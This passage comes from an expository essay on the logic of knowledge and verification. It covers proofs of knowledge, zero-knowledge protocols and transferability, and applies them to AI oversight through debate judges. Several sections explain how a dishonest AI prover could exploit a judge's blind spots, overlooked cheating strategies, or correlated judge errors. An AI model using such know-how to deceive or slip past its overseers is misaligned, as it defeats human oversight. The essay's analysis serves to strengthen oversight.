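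1. If F is a theorem, so is K F, which is only one symbol longer.
2. If the logic passed the test, every theorem would therefore have a proof of length polynomial in its own length.
3. The theorems include all the tautologies of propositional logic, so every tautology would have a short proof that a computer could check quickly.
4. That would imply NP = co-NP, where co-NP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Few complexity theorists expect this.

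To pass, a logic has to put more information into the assertion. Artemov and Kuznets try successively richer labels in place of K.

| Label on "F is known" | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| K | fails unless NP = co-NP | fails unless P = NP |
| number of reasoning steps | passes if one counts the lines of a proof | not shown |
| number and arrangement of steps | passes if one counts its symbols | not shown |
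| arrangement of steps, with the axioms used | passes | passes |

With the second kind of label, an agent that needs n steps to learn A → B and m steps to learn A needs m + n + 1 steps to learn B. A label for n steps adds n to the length of the assertion, so any assertion that an agent knows something after a million steps is very long. The labels in the last row are essentially Artemov's justification terms, without the sum operation and with separate constants for different kinds of axiom. Such a term records which axioms the proof uses and how it combines them, so an algorithm can rebuild the proof without guessing.

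The test has limits as a model of a judge. It covers only theorems of the logic, and Artemov and Kuznets leave conclusions that depend on assumptions for future work. Most of what a judge learns in a debate depends on assumptions, such as that a quotation is accurate. A logic can also pass the test when a particular proof is too long for the judge to read, because the bound is polynomial in the length of the assertion, and the term in the assertion can itself be very long.

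### Who certifies the procedure?

By Fischer and Zuck's definition, a judge knows a claim if its procedure outputs "true" and the procedure is a knowledge generator. A procedure is not a knowledge generator if it would wrongly output "true" in even one state of the system, perhaps after some strange message that no prover has yet discovered. The judge then knows nothing relative to that procedure, even where its verdicts are correct. A human or a language model that reads persuasive essays will almost certainly fail this standard. Halpern and colleagues can still describe such a judge as having beliefs, but not knowledge. They also allow for soundness restricted to certain formulas and data, which is more realistic for oversight. For example, a judge might be sound only about ten-line calculations.

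None of this lets the judge express doubt about its own procedure. Whether M ever errs is a property of the whole system, so the answer is the same in every state. If M never errs, K_J("M never errs") is automatically true, and the problem of logical omniscience recurs for knowledge about the judge's own procedure. Modelling a judge that doubts M requires several possible systems, in some of which M errs. Fischer and Zuck do use several systems to represent a verifier that doesn't know which protocol the prover is running, and they count a fact as known only if the verifier knows it in all of them. But they assume that the verifier follows its own protocol correctly.

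Somebody therefore has to certify the procedure by other means. For multiplying two primes or checking a tour, a programmer can prove in a few lines that the method is correct. Levesque's test also comes with a proof. Moses's condition would also require a proof that the procedure recognises every case of ignorance. With justification terms, a short program can check that each step follows, but the judge still has to trust the axioms.

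Nobody has such a proof for an essay in ordinary language. Testers can measure how often the judge is right on questions with known answers, but a dishonest prover will look for the cases where the judge is wrong. An opposing debater may help by pointing out the flaw in an essay. But the debater may know that there is an error (a fact) without knowing where it is (the value of a function), and the judge's procedure may need the location before it can check anything.

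## What a verifier may believe after a randomised protocol

Someone who types a password to show that they know it also reveals it. Cryptographers avoid this with a *proof of knowledge*, in which the prover answers random challenges that only someone who knows the secret could reliably answer. A cheating prover could still guess the challenges in advance, so the verifier can have only some degree of confidence that the prover knows the secret, and that confidence is easy to misinterpret.

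### The square-root protocol

Fischer and Zuck study a proof that the prover knows a square root of a number y modulo n. McCurley (1998), in *Zero knowledge example*, describes the same protocol as a way of proving one's identity. A trusted centre publishes n, the product of two large primes that it keeps secret. The prover picks a secret number x and publishes y, the remainder of x² modulo n. Each round then has four steps:

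1. The prover picks a random number z and sends the *commitment* u = z² mod n.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and sends the result b, which is 0 or 1.
3. The prover sends an answer w. If b = 0, w is z. If b = 1, w is zx mod n.
4. The verifier accepts the round if w² and u·y^b have the same remainder modulo n.

Suppose n = 77 and x = 10. Then y = x² mod n = 100 mod 77 = 23. The prover picks z = 5 and sends u = z² mod n = 25.

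| Challenge | Honest answer | Verifier's check |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | w = 5 | 5² = 25, which equals u |
| b = 1 | w = 5 × 10 = 50 | 50² = 2500 and uy = 25 × 23 = 575 both leave remainder 36 |

Anybody can find a root of 23 by trying every number when n is this small, but when n has several hundred digits, finding one without the primes is believed to be infeasible for an ordinary computer.

A cheat that doesn't know a root can prepare for either challenge, but not for both. To prepare for b = 0, it follows the honest procedure and sends the square of a number it knows. To prepare for b = 1, it works backwards from the answer. For example, it can choose w = 2 and find a u for which 23u leaves remainder 4 when divided by 77, such as u = 37 (23 × 37 = 851 = 11 × 77 + 4). It sends 37, and if the challenge is 1, it answers 2 and passes. If the challenge is 0, it needs a root of 37, which it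 doesn't have. The cheat would always pass if it knew the coin in advance, but it has to send u before it sees the coin, so it passes half the time.

### Two answers to one commitment

No other way of cheating can do substantially better, because anyone who can answer both challenges to the same commitment can compute a square root of y. Let w₀ and w₁ be the two answers. Since w₀² = u and w₁² = uy modulo n, dividing gives (w₁/w₀)² = y. In the example, 50/5 = 10, which is the secret. A prover that can't compute a root can therefore answer at most one of the two challenges, and it fails half the time. If the verifier requires a correct answer in each of 20 rounds, such a prover has about a one in a million chance of passing.

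The verifier never sees both answers for the same z, provided the prover picks a new z each round. If an honest prover used z = 5 twice and received different challenges, the verifier could divide one answer by the other and learn the secret.

Cryptographers turn this argument into a general definition. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) restates it for any relation between public inputs and *witnesses*, the secrets that fit them. Here the public input is the pair (77, 23), and its witnesses are the roots 10, 32, 45 and 67. A proof of knowledge has to meet two conditions:

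- Completeness: a prover that has a witness and follows the protocol always convinces the verifier.
- Knowledge soundness: there is a single machine, the *extractor*, that can find a witness by running any sufficiently convincing prover.

A prover is "sufficiently convincing" if it succeeds with a probability p above a threshold κ, called the *knowledge error*. In the usual version, the extractor's expected running time is at most a polynomial divided by p − κ, so extraction may take very long if p is barely above κ. The square-root protocol has a knowledge error of 1/2 after one round and 2^(−t) after t rounds.

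*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* uses the same property for *probabilistically checkable proofs*, long proofs that a verifier checks by reading a few randomly chosen places. In the version the paper uses, the number of places does not grow with the length of the proof. The knowledge error of a single check is at most 1/2, and checking several independent proofs reduces it.

The definition fits the idea of knowledge as an ability, because a prover knows a root if a feasible computation that uses the prover can produce one. But the definition describes a prover's whole strategy and does not directly describe the verifier's state after one run.

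### Fischer and Zuck's theorem

Fischer and Zuck describe that state with belief, their version of relative knowledge for machines that may make mistakes. Their theorem is as follows:

Suppose the verifier has accepted all t rounds. Then for every ε between 0 and 1, it believes with confidence 1 − δ that the prover can compute a root of y with probability at least 1 − ε, where δ = 1/(2^t ε).

For t = 20 and ε = 2^(−10), δ is 1/(2^20 × 2^(−10)) = 2^(−10). The verifier therefore believes with about 99.9% confidence that the prover has at least a 99.9% chance of computing a root. It can trade one number against the other. If it only needs the prover to have at least an even chance, ε is 1/2 and δ falls to 2^(−19), about one in 500,000.

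To prove this, Fischer and Zuck construct a machine M_Q for each strategy Q that the prover might follow. It starts from the prover's view at the end of an accepted run, which contains the prover's coin tosses and all the challenges. For each round i, it does the following:

1. It runs Q again from the beginning, with the same coin tosses and the same challenges up to round i − 1.
2. Nothing has changed so far, so Q sends the same commitment in round i as before.
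3. M_Q now gives Q the opposite challenge.
4. If Q's new answer also passes the check, M_Q has two answers to one commitment. It divides them and outputs a root.

If this fails in every round, M_Q outputs "?".

The probability that the verifier accepts and M_Q fails is at most 2^(−t). For any fixed coin tosses of the prover, there are 2^t possible sequences of challenges. If the prover passes on two of them, then in the first round where they differ it answers both challenges correctly after the same commitment, so M_Q finds a root from either run. M_Q can therefore fail after an accepted run only if the prover would have failed on every other sequence, and the verifier picks the single passing sequence with probability 2^(−t).

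With two rounds, for example, the possible challenge sequences are 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the prover passes on 00 and 01, M_Q can start from the run with 00, change the second challenge to 1 and find a root. If the prover passes only on 00, M_Q fails, but the verifier picks 00 only a quarter of the time.

The theorem has a second error term, ε, because a rerun may need more coin tosses than the original run. M_Q then tosses the extra coins itself, so its chance of finding a root from a state can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose that in more than a fraction δ of runs, the verifier accepted and M_Q had more than an ε chance of failing. M_Q would then fail after acceptance in more than δε = 2^(−t) of all runs, which contradicts the bound. If the reruns need no extra coins, M_Q is certain either to succeed or to fail from each state, and the error is at most 2^(−t) for every ε.

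The verifier can't run M_Q because it can't see the prover's private coin tosses, but its belief is correct as long as M_Q exists. An overseer who controls an AI system, however, may be able to run a copy of it again from the same point and ask a different question. But the AI system's answers to two questions about an essay don't usually combine into a proof of the essay's conclusion, whereas the protocol was designed so that two answers together yield the secret.

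### Every strategy the prover might follow

Fischer and Zuck consider it unrealistic to assume a probability distribution over the strategies a cheat might choose, so the verifier's belief has to hold for every strategy. In the final version of the theorem, M_Q may differ between strategies, but the verifier must use the same rule for all of them. It outputs "true" if it accepts every round and "?" otherwise.

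The theorem covers only provers that run in polynomial time, because M_Q has to run Q several times and so is feasible only if Q is. By contrast, the soundness condition of an ordinary interactive proof also protects the verifier against a prover with unlimited computing power, which could compute a root.

A single overlooked cheating strategy can break the guarantee. Suppose a cheating prover sends u = 0 and answers 0 to either challenge. Both sides of the verifier's check are then 0, so the prover passes every round without knowing anything about the roots of y. M_Q can't recover a root either, because it would have to divide 0 by 0. Testing the verifier against a thousand ordinary cheats would not reveal the problem. To prevent it, the verifier must reject a commitment of 0, a requirement that Fischer and Zuck don't state explicitly in their description of the protocol.

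### An error rate over all runs

For this theorem, Fischer and Zuck group together all states with the same n, y and number of rounds, *whether or not the verifier accepted*. The verifier's rule wrongly outputs "true" in at most a proportion δ of all these runs, and a run in which it outputs "?" counts as free of error. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the prover can compute a root in at least a proportion 1 − δ of the runs that the verifier accepts, although it is easy to misread it that way.

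The difference is greatest for a prover who always cheats. Suppose it guesses all 20 challenges in advance and prepares its commitments accordingly.

| | Average over 2^20 runs |
|---|---|
| Runs | 1,048,576 |
| Acceptances | 1 |
| Wrong acceptances | 1 |
| Errors as a share of all runs | about 0.0001% |
| Errors as a share of acceptances | 100% |

The theorem holds for this prover because the verifier very rarely errs, but every time the verifier accepts, it is wrong. Its 99.9% "confidence" correctly measures its rule's overall reliability, but is useless for judging a prover it has just accepted.

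Fischer and Zuck have another notion, *implicit belief*, that does depend on what the agent has seen. They illustrate it with an "oilracle", a device that detects underground oil and gives the right answer in 90% of places. Alice has oil under 1% of her yard. In 1,000 places, the device would output "yes" at 9 of the 10 with oil and 99 of the 990 without, so only 9 of its 108 "yes" answers, or 1 in 12, would be correct. This is the probability of oil at a place chosen at random from those where the device outputs "yes". They add that Alice can't strictly say that a particular spot has a 1/12 chance of oil, because it either has oil or doesn't.

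The two measures of confidence differ widely in this example. Suppose Alice follows a rule like the verifier's, concluding "oil" after a "yes" and nothing after a "no". She is wrong in 99 of 1,000 places, so her confidence measured over the whole yard is 90.1%. Among the places where she concludes there is oil, she is right in only 8.3%.

### What the judge has to add

To get from the error rate to a probability given acceptance, a judge needs to know how common honest provers are. Let π be the probability, before the protocol, that the prover knows a root. Assume that a prover who knows one always passes and that any other prover passes with probability 2^(−t). By Bayes' rule, the probability after acceptance is

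π / (π + (1 − π) 2^(−t)).

For 20 rounds, this gives:

| Before the protocol | After acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9999% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 51% |
| 0 | 0% |

If honest provers sometimes fail, the judge also needs to know how often they do.

The verifier can use an acceptance rate instead of π. If it accepts a particular strategy in a fraction a of runs, at most δ/a of those acceptances are errors. With δ = 2^(−10) and a = 1/2, the bound is 1 in 512. But the verifier has to know a, and a single accepted run doesn't establish it.

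Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, examine what a judge can conclude without a prior probability. They call an algorithm (α, β)-*reliable* for a claim φ if it says "Yes" with probability at least α when φ is true and at most β when φ is false. A "Yes" from even a highly reliable algorithm need not make φ probable, but it is evidence for φ. They define the weight an observation gives a hypothesis as the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, divided by the sum of its probabilities under all the hypotheses.

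Suppose Bob knows that a coin is either fair or double-headed, and sees it land heads. Heads was certain if the coin is double-headed and had a probability of 1/2 if it is fair. The weight of the evidence for a double-headed coin is therefore 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. The probability that the coin is double-headed also depends on how common such coins are, so it need not be 2/3.

In the square-root protocol, different cheats pass with different probabilities, so acceptance doesn't have a single weight. Halpern and Pucella address the same problem for a robot whose distance sensor may be off by one. The robot is certain to get a reading of at most 10 units if the wall is 9 units away. The probability of such a reading is 3/4 if the wall is at 10 units, 1/4 at 11 and 0 at 12. They compute a weight for each pair of distances, one within 10 units and one beyond 10 units, and report the lowest and highest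 weights, here 3/4 and 1. An (α, β)-reliable "Yes" has a weight of at least α/(α + β), as long as the agent can't already rule out φ. For 20 rounds of the square-root protocol, α is 1 and β is 2^(−20), so the weight is at least 0.999999.

A judge can then work backwards to the prior probability it would need. Halpern and Pucella calculate that a "Yes" from a (0.999, 0.001)-reliable algorithm makes φ at least 90% probable if φ's prior probability was at least 1%. A judge who wants to be 99% sure after 20 rounds of the square-root protocol needs a prior of at least about 1 in 10,600. Deciding whether the prior is that high is much easier than deciding whether the prover is honest, but a judge who knows nothing about how often provers of this kind cheat still can't do it.

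Suppose Alice tests whether a number is prime with Michael Rabin's randomised test, which always returns "Yes" for a prime and returns "Yes" at most half the time for other numbers. In an ordinary possible-worlds model, Alice already knows whether the number is prime if she can see it. To assign weights to evidence for claims of pure mathematics like this one, Halpern and Pucella therefore add "impossible" worlds, in which the laws of arithmetic fail. A "Yes" then has a weight of at least 2/3 as evidence that the number is prime. Whether a prover knows a root is a fact about the prover, so ordinary possible worlds are enough for that claim.

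The accuracy of accepted answers is an estimate of the probability that an answer is correct given acceptance, not of the error rate. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one language model questions another over several rounds and accepts or rejects its answer. The paper does not claim formal soundness, because a language model may miss flaws and raise spurious objections near the limit of its competence. It compares how often accepted and rejected answers are correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, the gap between the two rates nearly disappeared. In Halpern and Pucella's terms, α and β were then nearly equal, so acceptance had a weight of about 1/2 and barely changed the judge's prior probability.

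The accuracy of accepted answers depends on the questions as well as the verifier. If a verifier accepts correct answers with probability α = 0.9 and incorrect ones with probability β = 0.1, then on average 90% of the answers it accepts are correct when half the answers it sees are correct, but only 50% are when a tenth are. A test on easy questions can therefore make a verifier look much more trustworthy than it will be on hard ones.

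### Protocol runs as evidence

In IPJ, the logic of interactive proofs by Lehnherr and colleagues, the run of a protocol can be evidence. IPJ has justification terms, probabilities, and the operators K_P for the prover and K_V for the verifier. Both operators obey factivity and positive introspection, but not negative introspection.

The new term f_t^n stands for the verifier's view of a run in which the prover's part depends on evidence t. The number n measures the complexity of the run, such as the difficulty of the challenge. The verifier need not have access to t. The formula f_t^n:_V K_P φ means that the run justifies the verifier in believing that the prover knows φ. Two axioms correspond to the conditions on an interactive proof:

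- Completeness: t:_P φ → Pr(f_t^n:_V K_P φ) ≥ 1 − n^(−k)
- Soundness: ¬(t:_P φ) → Pr(f_t^n:_V K_P φ) ≤ n^(−k)

The run will very probably justify the verifier's belief if t is the prover's evidence for φ, and will very probably fail to justify it if t is not. For n = 100 and k = 3, "very probably" means with probability at least 0.999999.

The original definition requires that, for every k, the bounds hold beyond some threshold m. IPJ has no quantifiers to express this, so Lehnherr and colleagues use sets of formulas. The set I_{m,k} contains formulas for which both axioms hold whenever n > m. A formula counts as interactively provable if, for every k, it belongs to I_{m,k} for some m. In the square-root protocol with n rounds, a cheating prover passes with probability 2^(−n), which is below n^(−3) from n = 10 onwards, so a threshold of m = 9 is enough for k = 3.

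IPJ also has a limit case, in which the complexity is ω, a value larger than every whole number. If t is the prover's evidence for an interactively provable φ, the probability of f_t^ω:_V K_P φ is "almost 1", meaning that it is either 1 or less than 1 by an *infinitesimal*, a positive quantity smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If t is not the prover's evidence, the probability is almost 0. In the first case, the verifier also almost certainly obtains evidence for φ itself, because whatever the prover knows is true.

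The limit case for completeness follows from a *monotonicity* axiom, by which anything a run justifies is also justified by the corresponding run of greater complexity. The probability at ω is therefore at least as high as at every finite n. The limit case for soundness needs an upper bound, which monotonicity can't provide. The 2021 preprint's conditions on its models don't provide it either, so the models need a further condition.

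Lehnherr and colleagues argue in the preprint that everything IPJ can prove is valid. They only conjecture that the logic is complete, meaning that it can prove every valid formula. They don't announce a proof of the conjecture in the abstract of the 2022 journal version.

### A verifier who has been fooled

Lehnherr and colleagues intend their logic, IPJ, to cover dishonest provers, who occasionally convince the verifier of something false. But evidence in IPJ is factive for both agents (t:_V φ → φ), so f_t^n:_V K_P φ implies that the prover knows φ. If a dishonest prover guesses every challenge correctly and the verifier accepts, this formula is false, just as it would be if the verifier had rejected. IPJ has no formula that distinguishes a fooled verifier from an unconvinced one.

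This weakens the soundness axiom. The axiom can only count cases in which the prover knows φ, though it appears to limit the probability that a verifier is fooled. If the prover knows φ in none of the worlds that the axiom's probability ranges over, that probability is 0 for any protocol, including one whose verifier accepts everybody.

One could repair this by replacing the factive evidence with X_V, the verdict of the verifier's own algorithm, which may be wrong. Soundness then becomes

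¬K_P φ → Pr(X_V K_P φ) ≤ n^(−k).

This has the same form as the β half of (α, β)-reliability in Halpern and Pucella, and it limits how often a cheat succeeds.

The square-root protocol needs another change. If φ is "23 has a square root modulo 77", K_P φ is true of every prover, because φ is a truth of arithmetic. The verifier wants to know whether the prover has *a root*, which Fischer and Zuck can express because their agents know values of functions. In IPJ, t:_P φ means that the prover has the particular evidence t, but a verifier with evidence for that formula would have learned the prover's secret.

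Monotonicity causes trouble too. Together with soundness, it implies that even the shortest run almost never gives the verifier a justification when t is not the prover's evidence for φ:

1. By soundness, a run of complexity n justifies the verifier's belief with a probability of at most 1/n, for every n above some threshold.
2. By monotonicity, whenever a run of complexity 1 justifies the belief, the run of complexity n does so too.
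3. The probability for complexity 1 is therefore at most 1/n for every large n, so it is zero or infinitesimal.

If we read f_t^n:_V K_P φ as "the verifier accepts", the monotonicity axiom fails for the square-root protocol. A cheat passes one round half the time, but most cheats who pass the first round fail a later one, so the verifier can accept after one round and reject after more. Replacing factive evidence with the verifier's verdict therefore also means giving up this axiom.

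### Repeating the rounds

Many textbook protocols have a fairly high error rate in each round and reduce the overall error by repetition. Lehnherr and colleagues prove that if n independent pieces of evidence each support φ with a probability of at least 1 − r, then the probability of φ is at least 1 − r^n. Because evidence is factive, φ can be false only where all n pieces fail, which has a probability of at most r^n. With three pieces and r = 1/10, φ has a probability of at least 0.999.

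The lemma requires only that every *two* pieces be independent, but its proof multiplies the probabilities of all n, which isn't generally correct. For a counterexample, toss two fair coins and consider three pieces of evidence:

- The first fails if the first coin lands heads.
- The second fails if the second coin lands heads.
- The third fails if the coins match.

Each piece of evidence fails half the time, and any two are independent. But all three fail whenever both coins land heads, which has probability 1/4, not 1/8. If φ is false in exactly that case, its probability is 3/4, below the lemma's lower bound of 7/8. (The lemma assumes that all three pieces are evidence for φ in the actual world. We can satisfy this by adding a world with probability 0 where they are, and taking it as the actual world.) The lemma is correct if the pieces are jointly independent.

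Independence is much harder to obtain from an AI judge. Suppose a language model misses the flaw in 10% of its reviews of flawed arguments, and it reviews each argument 20 times. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing a flaw every time would be 10^(−20). But if the model always misses the flaw in 5% of these arguments, repetition can't bring the failure rate below 5%.

In the square-root protocol, the verifier tosses a new coin after each commitment, so a prover that can't answer both challenges has at most an even chance of passing that round, whatever it has learned from earlier ones. The verifier therefore doesn't need to assume that errors in different rounds are independent. A judge who rereads the same essay would have to assume this about each reading, because rereading adds no new random challenge.

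## What a verifier does not learn from a zero-knowledge proof

After the square-root protocol, the verifier is confident that the prover knows a root, but the verifier still doesn't know one. It might have learned something else from the prover's answers, such as the factors of n. A *zero-knowledge* protocol prevents this because, if the claim is true, the verifier gains nothing from the run that it could not have computed alone.

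Bledin (2007), in *Epistemic Lessons from Computer Science*, illustrates the idea with a cat who wants to convince a mouse that a path connects the two gates of a maze, without showing the path. The cat drops the mouse at a random spot, the mouse picks a gate at random, and the cat leads it there. If no path connects the gates, the cat can reach at most one of them from any spot, so it fails at least half the time. After many successes the mouse is confident that there is a path, but it has only seen a collection of walks to the gates. Bledin points out that these walks have some value, and that some of them might join up into a path through the maze. But the mouse could have collected similar walks without the cat, by entering at a random gate, wandering about and turning back.

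### A transcript the verifier could have made alone

Wang (2020), in *Zero-Knowledge and An Epistemic Characterization of it*, works through a protocol for *graph isomorphism*. A graph here is a set of numbered points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one gives the other. The prover claims that G₀ and G₁ are isomorphic, and knows a renumbering f that turns G₀ into G₁. Each round has four steps:

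1. The prover picks a random renumbering h and sends the graph H = h(G₁).
2. The verifier tosses a coin and sends the result b, which is 0 or 1.
3. The prover sends a renumbering g that turns G_b into H. If b = 1, g is h. If b = 0, g is f followed by h.
4. The verifier accepts the round if g(G_b) = H.

Suppose G₀ has the lines 1–2 and 2–3, and G₁ has the lines 1–2 and 1–3. Swapping 1 and 2 turns G₀ into G₁. If h sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2, then applying h to G₁ gives H, which has the lines 1–3 and 2–3. The prover answers b = 1 with h, and b = 0 with the renumbering that keeps 1 and swaps 2 and 3.

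If the graphs are not isomorphic, H can be isomorphic to at most one of them, so a cheating prover passes n rounds with probability at most 2^(−n).

To show that the verifier learns nothing else, cryptographers construct a *simulator*, a fast program that produces transcripts without the prover. For each round, it does the following:

1. It guesses a challenge b′, picks a random renumbering σ and computes H = σ(G_b′).
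2. It gives H to the verifier's program, which replies with a challenge b.
3. If b = b′, it records H, b and σ as the round. Otherwise it resets the verifier's program to the start of the round and tries again.

When G₀ and G₁ are isomorphic, a random renumbering of one has the same distribution as a random renumbering of the other. H therefore contains no information about b′, so the simulator's guess b′ matches b half the time, however the verifier chooses b. The simulator needs two attempts per round on average, and its transcripts have exactly the same distribution as real ones. A cheating prover can't do the same, because it can't reset the verifier after a failed round and try again.

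The definition requires a simulator for every polynomial-time verifier, including one that breaks the rules and chooses b by studying H. *Some Facets of Complexity Theory and Cryptography* distinguishes this from the weaker "honest-verifier" property, which only covers a verifier that follows the protocol. It also distinguishes *perfect* zero knowledge, where simulated and real transcripts have the same distribution, from *computational* zero knowledge, where no efficient test can tell them apart. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved that every problem in NP has a computational zero-knowledge protocol if secure bit commitments exist. (A bit commitment is the digital equivalent of putting a 0 or a 1 in a sealed envelope.)

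### What the verifier could already do

Security researchers often define a secret as unknown to an agent if the agent considers enough worlds possible in which the secret is different. *Knowledge and Security* (2013) explains that zero knowledge does not depend on there being many such worlds. If only one renumbering turns G₀ into G₁, then by the definition of K anybody who sees both graphs already knows it, so the renumbering is not secret in this sense.

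An epistemic formula for zero knowledge therefore has to be about what the verifier can compute. Halpern, Moses and Tuttle had left open whether any formula holds for exactly the zero-knowledge protocols. Halpern and colleagues found one in *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge*, their 2009 paper. In Wang's presentation, it concerns the verifier's ability to generate a *witness*, a string y that stands in some relation R to the initial states of the two parties. R can be any relation that a program can check in polynomial time. The formula uses the following abbreviation:

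G_V^{M,m,λ} R means the verifier knows that the program M, given the verifier's view at time m, will generate a witness for R with probability at least λ.

The protocol is *relation hiding* if, for every R and M, there are a program M′ and a negligible ε such that the following holds at the start of every run, for every m and λ:

(the prover has a witness for the claim ∧ G_V^{M,m,λ} R) → G_V^{M′,0,λ−ε} R

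"Negligible" means that ε eventually falls below n^(−k) for every k as the input length n grows. M and M′ must run in expected polynomial time, but both may depend on the verifier's strategy. The verifier can already generate at the start, with almost the same probability, any witness that it will be able to generate later. The theorem is that an interactive proof is computationally zero knowledge if and only if it is relation hiding, when the system includes its runs with every polynomial-time verifier.

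For example, let R be "y is a renumbering that turns G₀ into G₁". If the verifier has a 30% chance of finding such a renumbering after the run, it had almost a 30% chance beforehand. R could also be unrelated to the claim, such as "y is a Hamiltonian tour of G₀".

The formula allows the verifier to become convinced that the claim is true, because this does not count as a new ability. For example, let R be "y is the word 'yes', and the graphs are isomorphic". The verifier can generate such a y after the run, but a program that always prints "yes" could have done so before it. This is because the formula only covers runs in which the prover has a witness, and in those runs the graphs are isomorphic.

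One direction of the proof uses the simulator. Suppose the protocol is zero knowledge and M generates a witness from the verifier's final view with probability λ. Before the run, the verifier can use the simulator to produce a fake view and run M on it. This combined program, M′, succeeds almost as often as M, since otherwise comparing their success rates would distinguish fake views from real ones.

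The proof of the other direction assumes that the protocol is relation hiding and, for each verifier strategy, constructs a relation whose witnesses the verifier can generate after the interaction. By relation hiding, the verifier can also generate them before the interaction. A program that does this can be used to build a simulator whose output no efficient test can distinguish from real views.

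The theorem treats any polynomial-time computation as something the verifier could have done alone. Pass (2006), in *A Precise Computational Approach to Knowledge*, considers this too loose. Suppose a researcher has found a correlation in a large public database and proves in zero knowledge that it exists. Under the standard definition, the proof might still make it much easier for the verifier to find a second, moderately hard correlation, such as one between race and a disease. A judge with little computing power could thus save years of work through a protocol that counts as zero knowledge. Pass's *precise* zero knowledge requires that the verifier could have reconstructed its view of each run in about the time it spent on that run, say at most twice as long.

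### Hiding only the prover's evidence

IPJ, the logic of interactive proofs, contains a weaker notion. Lehnherr and colleagues call a protocol *evidentially zero-knowledge* if the verifier has only a negligible probability of learning the prover's own evidence. With f_t^n for the verifier's view of a run, the main axiom is

t:_P φ → Pr(f_t^n:_V t:_P φ) ≤ n^(−k),

for the same formulas and thresholds as in IPJ's completeness and soundness axioms. A second axiom makes the probability almost 0 in the limit case. If t is the renumbering f, the run should convince the verifier that the prover knows the graphs are isomorphic without giving it f.

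IPJ can't express the original definition of zero knowledge. To do so, IPJ would have to include the simulator as an agent and state that simulated transcripts are indistinguishable from real ones. But transcripts are terms in IPJ, and its formulas cannot compare two terms.

Lehnherr and colleagues argue that a protocol whose real and simulated transcripts are *statistically* almost the same is also evidentially zero-knowledge. The converse is false. Suppose the prover runs the graph protocol and then also sends the prime factors of a 600-digit number that the verifier has been trying to factor. The verifier still has almost no chance of learning f, so the protocol remains evidentially zero-knowledge. But if factoring is hard, the protocol isn't relation hiding, because the verifier can now generate a witness for "y is a prime factor of my number". An overseer who wanted to limit what a judge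 learns would need relation hiding, the stronger property.

### Conviction without understanding

A zero-knowledge proof can also convince a verifier that a theorem is true without showing why. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) describes protocols that give very strong evidence that a theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof, without revealing any information about that proof. A convinced verifier still could not explain why the theorem holds or adapt the proof to a similar problem.

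Suppose an AI system proves to an overseer in zero knowledge that it has a formal proof that a program meets its specification. The overseer can rely on the program, but does not learn which parts of the code the proof depends on, or whether the proof would still hold after a small change to the code. The protocol's soundness does not provide this understanding, so a designer who wants the overseer to have it must require it separately.

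Intuitionistic logic can express the difference, because in it a statement counts as true only if there is a proof of it. Artemov and Protopopescu (2014), in *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic*, add an operator for knowledge that comes from verification, written here as Ver. Two of their principles are:

- A → Ver A. Given a proof of A, one can check it, so A is verified.
- Ver A → ¬¬A. What is verified cannot be false.

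They reject Ver A → A because one can verify that A has a proof without obtaining the proof. Their examples include zero-knowledge protocols, the testimony of an authority, and classified sources. They also reject Ver(A ∨ B) → (Ver A ∨ Ver B) because a verification can leave open which of the two is true, as can an ordinary proof in Kramer's logic.

The second principle is slightly too strong for randomised protocols, because a cheating prover can get lucky and make the verifier accept a false claim. Artemov and Protopopescu also have a logic of belief that omits this principle, and that logic better fits a verifier who may have been fooled.

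### Showing the transcript to an auditor

Suppose the overseer saves the transcript of the graph protocol, and an auditor later finds that every check in it succeeds. This doesn't show that the graphs are isomorphic, because if the challenges are coin tosses, the simulator can produce a transcript that passes every check even when they are not. The overseer was convinced because the prover sent H before anybody could know b. The auditor must either trust the overseer that this happened or run the protocol again with new coin tosses.

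Somebody who proves their identity to a gatekeeper may not want the gatekeeper to be able to prove to others that they met. A zero-knowledge proof can prevent this, but Pass shows that standard zero knowledge does not always guarantee such deniability. Suppose the gatekeeper's program takes n^50 steps in 1% of runs and n steps in the rest. For one well-known protocol, the simulator, which fakes the gatekeeper's view without the prover, runs this program n² times, so for n = 100 it will almost certainly hit the slow case. Faking a view this way would then take at least 100^50 steps, so a view that the gatekeeper obtained in 100 steps is plausible evidence of a real meeting.

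The auditor does not have a *transferable* proof. *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran, 2009) calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps. The paper's main example of a proof that is not transferable is a version of Rabin's randomised test for primes that tries smaller numbers at random. If the number being tested is not prime, at most a quarter of the smaller numbers pass. For instance, 65 is 5 × 13, but 8, 18, 47 and 57 all pass. Four numbers drawn at random would all pass for 65 less than once in 10,000 attempts, so four passes are strong evidence for the person who drew them. A reader who sees only the list can't tell whether its author drew the numbers at random or selected them. Similarly, the reader of a zero-knowledge transcript can't tell whether the challenges were random or selected.

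Easwaran calls transferability a social virtue because mathematicians working alone would have no use for it. An overseer who only needs to make a decision doesn't need it either, but an organisation does if others have to review its decisions. D'Alessandro (2023), in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, also considers whether other experts can correct the mistakes in a proof. A zero-knowledge transcript also does badly by this standard, because it contains no argument for an expert to correct.

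According to Ilango (2025), in *Gödel in Cryptography*, Goldreich and Oren showed in 1994 that zero-knowledge proofs need both interaction and a small risk of accepting a false claim. A proof in a single message would also be transferable, since the verifier could forward it to convince others, which it could not do before.

Ilango therefore relaxes the definition. A proof is *effectively* zero knowledge if a chosen formal system, such as the standard axioms of mathematics, has no short proof that a simulator does not exist. Under three unproved but well-studied assumptions, Ilango constructs such proofs with a single message and no risk of accepting a falsehood. For any security property of zero knowledge whose violation can be tested efficiently, there is also a single-message proof that has it. These proofs are not deniable. An auditor would want this, because the auditor could check the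 message without trusting the overseer, although neither of them would learn the underlying proof.

### Whether these are proofs at all

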